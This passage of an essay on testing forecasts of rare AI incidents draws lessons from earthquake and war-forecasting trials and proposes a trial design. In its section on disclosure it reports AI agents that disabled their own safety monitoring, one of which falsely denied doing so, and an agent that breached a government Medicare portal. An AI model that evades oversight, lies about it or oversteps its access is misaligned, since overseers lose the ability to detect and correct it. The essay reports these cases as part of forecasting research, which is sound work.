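Earthquake scientists have run live tests of rare events for two decades. In the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) experiment, seismologists forecast how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more would occur in and around California from the start of 2006 to the end of 2010. They made a separate forecast for each of 7,682 cells a tenth of a degree wide. The organisers specified the earthquake catalogue and the statistical tests in advance.

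Ya-Ting Lee and colleagues reported in 2011 that 31 qualifying earthquakes had occurred, in 22 of the cells. One was a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in northern Mexico in April 2010, and 16 of the others were associated with it. Counting that sequence as one event would leave 15 events, but the experiment's standard tests treated earthquakes as independent.

Even so, when Jeremy Zechar and colleagues compared 17 forecasts in 2013, the same one was best whether or not they included aftershocks. It came from a model that smoothed a map of where earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more had occurred since 1981. Thirty-one earthquakes were informative because earthquake risk differs enormously between places, so the forecasts for a fault and for a quiet plain may differ by a factor of hundreds. The skilled forecaster in the power calculation separated high-risk questions from low-risk ones by a factor of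 only 11. It is unclear whether anybody can separate high and low AI risks as sharply as a map of past earthquakes separates high and low earthquake risks.

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) grew out of RELM and began work in California in 2007. By 2018 it had testing centres on four continents. In many of its experiments, modellers hand over their software and the testing centre runs it on data from an agreed source, so the modellers can't adjust their forecasts during the experiment. CSEP also tests forecasts for the whole world, which gives it more large earthquakes to test against. The RELM region had one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in five years, while the world has about 15 in a typical year.

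### Wars

Wars are a closer comparison, because people cause them and a few wars account for most of the deaths. The Violence Early Warning System (ViEWS), a project at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts deaths in armed conflict. In its first competition, researchers had until September 2020 to forecast how the number of deaths would change between October 2020 and March 2021.

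In *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can*, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) reported that models could predict changes better than a baseline, and that a combination of all the models did significantly better than the average entry. A later paper by the organisers reported that, on common measures, a model that always predicted no change beat most of the entries. The results may differ because the papers used different measures or baselines. Either way, the models were poor at predicting outbreaks of war in places that had been peaceful, which are the cases people most want warnings of.

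For the 2023/24 challenge, the organisers published their plan just as the live period began. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes entries from 13 teams. The teams received data up to April 2024 and had submitted final forecasts by 23 June for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They could forecast deaths for every country, for squares about 55 km across in Africa and the Middle East, or for both. The organisers asked for a range of possible death counts with probabilities, because the most likely count is usually zero even where the risk of war is worrying. A team could instead submit a single number, which the organisers would turn into a range using a standard formula.

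A committee of four people from universities, a consultancy, the German foreign ministry and the UN would judge the entries, but the ViEWS team would calculate the scores. The death counts would come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which is based in the same university department as some of the organisers. The forecasters and scorers were therefore less separate than in EMBERS, although most of the competing teams came from elsewhere.

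The published version of *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87% of past country-months and 99% of past months for the small squares had no deaths. With about 190 countries, a year has roughly 2,300 country-months, so about 300 of them should have deaths, six times the 50 events in the power calculation. Yet the organisers thought one year would be too short, and they also asked every team for backtests on each year from 2018 to 2023.

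The scores of their simple benchmarks show why. The main measure is the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to numbers. Lower scores are better.

| Benchmark for each country | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 23.02 | 120.97 | 53.54 | 56.84 |
| Same as the last known month | 9.48 | 131.02 | 678.96 | 158.16 |
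| Drawn from its past 12 months | 9.15 | 124.00 | 50.36 | 49.36 |
| Drawn from any country's past 20 years | 22.46 | 120.25 | 52.72 | 56.17 |

The benchmark based on a country's past 12 months was the best on average. But in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it did worse than a forecast of no deaths anywhere in the world. A trial covering only 2022 would have ranked that useless forecast above the benchmark that was best on average. Repeating the last known month did almost as well as any benchmark in 2019 but very badly in 2023, probably because the last month of data, October 2022, fell at the height of a war in Ethiopia that ended soon afterwards.

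A few wars dominate the scores. For the benchmark that forecast no deaths, nine of the ten worst errors came from Ethiopia and Ukraine. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports conflict deaths in 77 countries from August 2024 to July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166, more than three times as many as Israel and Palestine combined, which had the second-highest total.

The score adds to the problem by giving violent months much more weight than quiet ones. Hegre and colleagues consider a forecast that gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths. It scores 1.01 if nobody dies and 81.81 if 101 people do, so one violent month counts as much as 81 quiet ones. They therefore also use a version of the logarithmic score that sorts deaths into eleven ranges, from zero to more than 1,000, and adds one imaginary forecast to each range to prevent infinite penalties. The 12-month benchmark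 clearly beat the forecast of no deaths on that score in every year, including 2022.

The organisers added the 12-month benchmark only after their committee recommended it, and did not formally judge the entries against it because the teams hadn't known about it at the start. This was fair to the teams, but it left the strongest simple baseline out of the official contest.

### Ways round rarity

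RELM and ViEWS both pooled many cells. A trial of AI incidents could likewise ask about every combination of country, industry and type of harm, but splitting questions more finely does not create more events. Suppose the organisers in the power calculation divide each question into ten narrower ones, so the baseline falls to 0.2%, and the skilled forecaster gives 1.1% to a tenth of them and 0.1% to the rest. The Brier test would then need about 27,000 questions but still only 54 events. The narrower questions help only if the forecaster can use the extra detail.

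Pooling more places or types of harm adds events, but it relies on skill carrying over from one type to another. If 45 of the 50 events in a trial are deepfake frauds, the trial mainly tests forecasts of fraud, and the winner may have no skill at forecasting attacks on power grids. A trial of severe AI incidents would probably cover the whole world from the start, so it couldn't gain events by expanding to new places, as the earthquake tests did.

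Pooling can also improve the baseline. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which describes one team's entry in the ViEWS challenge, compares its models with a benchmark that uses the past year's monthly deaths in a square and the eight squares around it. This gives 108 past values instead of 12. A baseline for a rare type of AI incident could likewise use data from similar types, if the organisers can agree on which types are similar.

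Running the trial for longer is the simplest solution, but it assumes that the forecaster and the world stay much the same. RELM could wait five years because faults move slowly. AI developers replace their models within months, so a forecasting system might no longer be in use by the time it had been tested on 50 severe incidents. The wait would be shorter if incidents became more frequent. With three severe incidents in the first year and 50% more each year, the total would pass 50 in the sixth year instead of the seventeenth, but a fixed baseline of 2% would be badly out of date by then.

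Counting minor incidents would supply events much faster, but it assumes that frequent small incidents help predict rare large ones. That assumption is safe for earthquakes. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. RELM's 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more would imply about 0.3 of magnitude 6.95 or more, and there was one. The success of the model based on magnitude 2 earthquakes suggests that small earthquakes also show where larger ones are likely.

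No comparable law is known for AI incidents, and industrial safety shows the danger of assuming one. In 1931 the insurance researcher Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury, and many managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refineries were safe from such disasters. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a drop in those injuries was little evidence that an explosion had become less likely.

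Most entries in the AI incident databases may be common, less severe incidents. A count of deepfake scams would probably be of little help in predicting whether an AI agent will shut down a hospital. A forecaster could do very well on a thousand such entries and still have no skill at predicting the incidents that matter most.

Near misses are more promising when they are early steps towards the disaster in question. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and enters another company's systems, as happened to Hugging Face, has already done much of what a more damaging attack would require. A trial could reasonably treat such break-ins as evidence about worse ones if companies report them consistently.

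Near misses test only one of the two factors in a forecast of disasters. The rate of disasters equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the share that turn into disasters, and near misses that end harmlessly provide only an upper limit on that share. If 100 break-ins occur in a year and none becomes a disaster, the rule of three puts that limit at about 3%. A forecaster who correctly predicts another 100 break-ins for the following year could therefore expect anywhere from zero to about three disasters.

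## Forecasts of capability jumps and of reported misuse

Severe AI incidents are rare, but companies often release new models and regularly report misuse of current ones, so an evaluator could score forecasts of capability jumps or reported misuse within months. However, capability tests can change or become too easy to measure further progress while a question is still open, and companies choose which misuse cases to disclose and when.

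### What counts as a jump

New models usually beat old ones, so a forecast that AI will improve isn't very informative. A capability jump is an improvement well beyond the trend. To ask forecasters about a jump, the organisers have to state the trend, the date and how large a departure from the trend counts.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. After m months, the trend is therefore

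27 × 2^(m/3.6) hours

which gives 54 hours after 3.6 months, around 10 March 2027. A jump might be any result above 108 hours, twice the trend. In late June the same result would be no jump at all, because the trend reaches 108 hours by then.

A factor of two is about as large as the measurement error. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) says its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. If that is a 95% range, a model exactly on trend has a 2.5% chance of measuring above 108 hours. The starting figure of 27 hours also has an error, and if the two errors are independent, the chance of a false jump rises to about 8%. If real jumps happened in one period out of twenty, most recorded jumps would be false.

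METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on about 230 tasks. If h is the horizon and L is the time a task takes a person, the assumed chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln L)))

This is 50% when L equals h, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because one curve has to fit both easy and hard tasks, better results can lower the estimated horizon. When METR edited the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Fixing a model's careless errors could therefore erase a jump in its estimated horizon.

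The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shows how much such details can matter. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. With the long-run doubling time of seven months, the trend for a model released two and a half months later was 6.4 hours, so a jump would have required twice that, or 12.8 hours. Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, just short of the threshold. Yet Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, treated this result as enough reason to abandon a forecast made seven weeks earlier.

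The 12-hour estimate had also been corrected. On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by the full 20%, it was about 15 hours before the fix, and the question would have resolved "yes" in February and "no" in March.

It is safer to define a jump as a multiple of the starting figure, with both figures measured the same way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If all the horizons are 2.3 times too high, a rise from 27 to 108 hours becomes a rise from 12 to 47, which is still fourfold.

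Equal multiples of a time horizon don't always mean equal progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the jumps between early, weak models are a poor base rate for jumps today.

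A series of questions about jumps can also miss a gradual acceleration. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, with no very large jumps. It is now about 110 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found an acceleration in several measures, apparently from 2024, but only in retrospect. Someone who asked every quarter whether a jump had occurred might have got "no" each time while the pace nearly doubled, so the doubling time needs a separate question.

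### Measures that change or wear out

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A forecasting question written in 2025 about Tier 4 scores in 2027 would now concern a revised test. It also couldn't detect a jump, because scores can rise by at most 2.4 points.

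SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, failed in another way. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so a forecaster who missed the final score can't easily tell how much of the error came from the benchmark.

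METR's older task set has also become inadequate. In March 2026 it had no tasks longer than 30 hours. About 15% of the tasks were public, and leaving those out cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Resolving a question about a 108-hour horizon therefore depends on whether METR can build tasks long enough to test it. If it can't, the evaluator may have to void the question, which is most likely if AI has improved a great deal.

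Even the estimated trend can change. When METR (2026) introduced a new task set in January, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts the resulting growth at about tenfold a year, compared with the old estimate of a doubling every seven months. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 with a horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating one year from that release gives a horizon of about 16 hours on the old trend and about 50 on the new one.

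The 27 hours reported in November 2026 is far above the first figure and far below the second. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed again, but it shows why the organisers should write the trend into a question as a number of hours on a date, rather than refer only to "METR's trend".

### Models that outsiders can't test

METR doesn't promise to measure every important model, and its evaluations usually take at least one or two weeks. When it last updated its list of gaps, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published time horizon. A capability jump could therefore happen before a forecast's deadline but appear in METR's data only afterwards, or never.

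The strongest models are a bigger gap, because companies use them internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to such models and concluded that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single step up, with Anthropic's Mythos, and no other change of pace.

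It is still unclear whether there was a capability jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well. Outsiders can't investigate much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Restricting a question to public models makes it answerable, but a forecaster who correctly expects a capability jump inside a company may wait months for credit or get none.

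### A company's own safety threshold

A forecast that a company will announce that its AI has crossed one of the company's own safety thresholds can come true because of what the company expects, not what it has observed. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress applies if the company either observes a sufficient speed-up or expects one. Anthropic's amended S-1 (2026), a filing for its stock-market listing, stated on 10 November that the company had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

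A question about whether Anthropic would announce this by the end of 2026 would resolve "yes", but one about whether AI had already produced the speed-up would remain open, at least by Anthropic's account. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who works at METR, had read METR's evidence differently a few days earlier and thought the threshold had "already been crossed". In a separate review, METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

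The announcement is thus mainly evidence about what Anthropic expected. It may also reflect the kind of document it appeared in, since a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose a risk early.

Companies can also remove a threshold. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast, among other things, whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of four risks during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The median forecast for the fourth risk, persuasion, was 40%, but OpenAI removed that category in April, so the question could not be resolved.

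On the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Epoch AI thinks some forecasters' probabilities were too low because they expected OpenAI to be reluctant to admit to higher risks. As with near misses, their probabilities partly reflected how candid they expected the company to be.

### How live forecasts of AI progress turned out

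The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has the best-documented set of resolved forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes on three benchmarks and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025:

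| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are the chances of AI doing at least this well, all four results fell in roughly the top fifth of superforecasters' probability distributions. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see this about once in 600 times. But the same advances in language models drove all four results, so this was closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

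The participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, while the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

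Individual participants also failed to beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but showed no sign of beating the trend baseline. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which helped the baselines. Even so, forecasters should have to beat the trend baseline before claiming skill at forecasting AI progress.

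The institute's later project, the LEAP panel, has few final results because its earliest deadlines are at the end of 2026, but several answers are already fairly clear. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a question about the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

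The apparent four-year error comes from a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had together solved three, but none had solved more than one. The forecast for 2026 and the result therefore differed by about three problems. The benchmark also replaces its problems regularly, so later scores may be lower, although the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more.

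LEAP also asked about METR's stricter horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos.

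Starting from 1.5 hours, the old doubling time of seven months gives 3.4 hours by the end of December, the same as the experts' median. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 7.6 hours. The experts may not have done this calculation, but their forecast matches what someone who hadn't noticed the acceleration would have predicted.

In an earlier round, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Now that AI has solved one, the forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but only because the deadline was too distant for the score to reflect any error about timing.

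The 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed had much better results:

| Benchmark | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

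The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The respondents were forecasting only one year ahead, and most came to the survey through AI Digest, the publication that ran it. Half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. People with such views were less likely to underestimate AI, but that doesn't mean they were better forecasters in general. The respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem, and the figure was about 0.6%.

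The survey's organisers caused some errors. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The organisers didn't update the starting figures until several weeks after launch, so early and late respondents were working from different information.

The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Applying the forecast's growth rate to the correct figure gives $22 billion, which removes about 40% of the error.

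Cotra, who came third in that survey, predicted in January 2026 that METR's 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40. In March Cotra called this "much too conservative" and guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which is close to the January forecast. METR used different tasks and the year isn't over, so the March guess may still prove more accurate, and an evaluator should score both.

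### What companies choose to reveal

Reports of misuse usually come from the company whose product was misused. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. According to OpenAI's account, relayed in The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who didn't know its purpose, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. OpenAI also said the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under their names.

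OpenAI chose when to publish this announcement, which campaigns to include and how to describe them. It could also have waited longer so that it could keep watching the accounts. A forecast that OpenAI would report a Russian campaign in October was therefore partly a forecast of its publishing schedule. OpenAI can also monitor its own users but not propagandists who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

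Reports of misbehaving agents have the same problem. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Its agents may have behaved unusually badly in those months, or its investigators may have made the most progress on cases from that period. A forecaster who treated the dates as a trend could easily mistake the progress of an investigation for a change in the agents. Four cases published in one batch also reflect a single decision to publish, so a forecaster who predicted them should get credit for one success.

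An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

If someone had asked in May whether an AI agent would break into a government system by the end of June, an evaluator checking public evidence in July or August would have found no record of this breach and might well have resolved the question "no". A forecaster who had given the event 80% would then have received a Brier score of 0.64, instead of the 0.04 they would have received if the question had been resolved correctly. Any OpenAI employee who already knew about the breach could have scored almost perfectly on a question asked in July about what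 the government would announce that autumn.

Sometimes the victim is the company itself. dprkay links to a report by OpenAI about a breach of its own research infrastructure on 19 July. The breach happened during tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack, and no outside victim could have reported it.

### The act, its detection and its publication

A forecast of reported misuse contains three forecasts: that somebody will do something, that the company will notice, and that it will tell the public. If A is the number of acts, d the share that the company detects and r the share of those that it reports, the expected number of reports is

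A × d × r

If a company detects 20% of 100 influence campaigns in a year and reports half of those it detects, the public hears about 10. If there are only 80 campaigns the next year, but the company detects 40% of them and still reports half of those, the public hears about 16. Reports have risen by 60% while misuse has fallen by 20%. Someone who sees only the reports can't tell whether the number of campaigns, the detection rate or the reporting rate changed.

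The chance of detecting misbehaviour can also depend on the misbehaviour itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. If agents become better at weakening monitoring and hiding it, d falls as their behaviour gets worse, and the number of reports could drop even when a forecaster has correctly predicted more misbehaviour.

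Outsiders can score forecasts of publication by checking whether a report appeared on a company's site by a certain date. A publication date shows only that the company detected the case earlier. Outsiders can score forecasts of detection only if the company records when it first noticed each case and lets an evaluator see the full log, including cases it never publishes.

Forecasts of the acts themselves are the hardest to score, because a later disclosure can change a "no" to a "yes", as with the Medicare portal. A lack of disclosure can't confirm a "no" unless the act is one that somebody other than the company would notice and report, such as a theft from a bank that must tell its regulator.

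Using published reports to score forecasts of acts also favors forecasts that understate how often those acts happen. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a certain kind of campaign in a given month, and a 10% chance that a company reports it before the question closes. A campaign will then appear in the record in only 6% of months. A forecaster who gives 60% can expect a worse Brier score (0.35) than one who gives 6% (0.06). The 6% forecast is accurate for published reports, but it understates the chance of a campaign tenfold.

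## A design for a live, independently scored trial of AI incident forecasts

Nobody seems to have run a trial of AI incident forecasts like the one IARPA ran for protests. The closest thing to an official discussion in 2026 was a workshop on AI incident management that NIST, the US standards agency, held on 14 May. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, wrote that the agency planned to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI systems and to write recommendations for responding to harm from misuse and malfunctions. Neither involves forecasting. McGregor, who directs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, listed "Hindcasting...Nowcasting...Forecasting" among the topics for NIST, but didn't say how anyone would test the forecasts.

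The design below is therefore a proposal. It separates the forecaster from the evaluator, as EMBERS did, and takes many of its rules for fixing a test in advance from earthquake science. After six months of preparation, including a rehearsal whose scores don't count, the trial would start on 1 July 2027 and last three years. The worked examples use invented forecasts and outcomes.

### Who does what

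| Job | Who would do it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | Five people, including an incident editor, a security specialist and two experienced tournament question writers | They can't forecast or see forecasts |
| Forecasting | Up to 15 teams of people, AI systems or both | One official forecast per team on each question |
| Holding forecasts | A custodian, such as a university library | It opens them early only to pass on a warning |
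| Compiling events | The evaluator's analysts, with two adjudicators for yes-or-no questions | They can't see forecasts |
| Scoring | The evaluator's statistician | Must use code that the organisers publish before the start |
| Paying | A foundation or a government science agency | Pays for all three years in advance and has no say in questions or outcomes |

EMBERS had no separate custodian. Muthiah and colleagues write that the alerts went to "MITRE/IARPA" in real time, so MITRE's analysts may have been able to read them while compiling the list of protests. That probably did little harm, since it is clear whether a newspaper reported a march. AI incidents involve many more borderline cases, and an analyst who knows that a respected team gave an event an 80% chance may be more likely to decide that it happened.

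Limiting each team to one official forecast stops it from entering twenty variants and advertising the luckiest. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) similarly allows only one prize-eligible bot per user. It also bans a "human in the loop" and requires each bot to explain its reasoning. AI-only teams in the trial could follow the same rules, while mixed teams would declare who can change a forecast.

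To find events, the analysts could start with a method from *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools records from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, a third public repository. A language model groups records of the same harmful event, including later lawsuits and fines. When in doubt, it keeps records separate, because a wrong merger erases an incident while a missed merger only leaves a duplicate. This rule works well for listing possible events, but duplicates would inflate a count, so people should make the final decision about which records to merge.

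### Sealing the forecasts

On each issue date, every team sends the custodian one file with its forecasts and its system's version number, and another with its reasons. The team also calculates each file's hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one digit in the file changes. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. The custodian publishes all the hashes that day. When it later publishes the files, anyone can recalculate the hashes and confirm that neither the teams nor the custodian has changed the files.

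*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this method for a contest between AI forecasters on prediction-market questions. Each forecaster adds a long random string, called a salt, before calculating the hash. *Foresight Arena* records probabilities in steps of 0.01%, so without a salt, a file with one forecast would have only 10,001 possible contents, and a rival could hash them all in moments and see which one matched.

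A hash alone doesn't stop a team from withholding a forecast that turned out badly, so the custodian needs the files from the start. Foresight Arena also stores its hashes on a public blockchain so that entrants don't have to trust an organiser. The trial could get most of that protection by posting each day's hashes in several independent archives. A blockchain wouldn't help with the harder problem of deciding whether an AI incident happened. Foresight Arena takes its outcomes from the system that settles the prediction markets, but somebody would have to judge the outcomes in this trial.

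### Fixing the rest of the test

Modellers who submit earthquake forecasts for testing must specify them "with zero degrees of freedom". Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* that modellers and testers agree on the data sources and measures beforehand, and that neither may reinterpret the observations afterwards. AI incidents require too much judgement for a trial to follow the last rule completely, but its organisers can fix nearly everything else in advance.

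The independent scorers should score each forecast as it stood on its issue date. For example, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened on 19 December 2025 and asked about attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. Its archived page gives a "final crowd forecast" of 4%, from just before the question closed. By then more than six months had passed without a qualifying attack, so a low forecast took little foresight. The forecasts made in December would be a much better test of foresight.

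The baselines should be rules, because fixed numbers go out of date. The main baseline could use the previous twelve months' counts for monthly counts and the frequency over the previous eight quarters for yes-or-no questions. The organisers publish the code for both rules before the start, and the rules use a rolling window of data. Since the databases keep growing, the organisers should also fix in advance a baseline that extends the past year's growth, and credit a team with skill at forecasting counts only if it beats both count baselines.

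The scoring plan has to name one main comparison, because if 15 teams with no skill each take a test at the 5% level, there is about a 54% chance that at least one will pass. Comparing the average of all the teams' forecasts with the baseline needs only one test. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that combined earthquake models sometimes beat every individual model and are never much worse than the best one, which nobody can identify in advance. The organisers can still rank individual teams, using a stricter threshold. The plan should also state that the statistician will fill in missing forecasts with the baseline and score disputed outcomes both ways.

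Each team logs every change to its models, prompts, data sources and filters, and a change takes effect only on the next issue date. Readers should be able to see beside the scores changes such as EMBERS's 2015 switch to new date-reading software, which damaged its forecasts for Brazil. Companies can update a commercial model without renaming it, so AI teams should also run the same twenty test questions on each issue date and save the answers. The evaluator should also log events such as a new editors' guide or a change in the software that the OECD uses to classify incidents.

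The evaluator scores forecasts against dated snapshots and gives copies to the custodian. After each outcome is final, the custodian publishes all the forecasts, including those from teams that have dropped out. It should also put them in a permanent archive, because forecasting programmes can close. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, has ended. Its archive preserves leaderboards and the crowd's forecasts on 298 scored questions, out of 409 published. It doesn't show individual forecasts, so outsiders can't use it to rescore a forecaster with a different rule.

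### Three levels of question

The trial asks about common, moderate and severe events separately, so that success with common events can't pass for skill with severe ones.

| Level | Forecasts per team each year | When the evaluator settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly counts in ten categories of one database | 120 | Two weeks after the month ends |
| Thirty moderate events each quarter | 120 | Three months after the quarter ends |
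| Severe events over a year | 5 | Six months after the year ends |

### A monthly count

On 30 June 2027, a team forecasts how many healthcare incidents and hazards the OECD's monitor will show for July. Good Judgment Open used the same category for its 2026 question. The monitor suits this level because each month's entries appear quickly, although Mengesha and colleagues warn that some of its entries are composite stories rather than single events.

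Suppose the count was below 40 in two of the past twelve months, in the 40s in four, in the 50s in four, in the 60s in one and at 70 or more in one. The baseline adds one imaginary month to each range so no range gets a 0% probability.

| Count | Baseline | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 40 | 18% | 5% |
| 40 to 49 | 29% | 20% |
| 50 to 59 | 29% | 40% |
| 60 to 69 | 12% | 25% |
| 70 or more | 12% | 10% |

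On 14 August the evaluator saves a snapshot with a count of 63. The statistician treats the forecast as four yes-or-no questions, on whether the count would be below 40, 50, 60 and 70, and averages the four Brier scores, so that forecasts closer to the actual count get more credit. The team gave "yes" probabilities of 5%, 25%, 65% and 90%. Only the last answer was yes, so the team scores 0.124, and the baseline scores 0.213. In October the OECD relabels some entries and the count on its site falls to 58, but the score stays the same.

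### A moderate event

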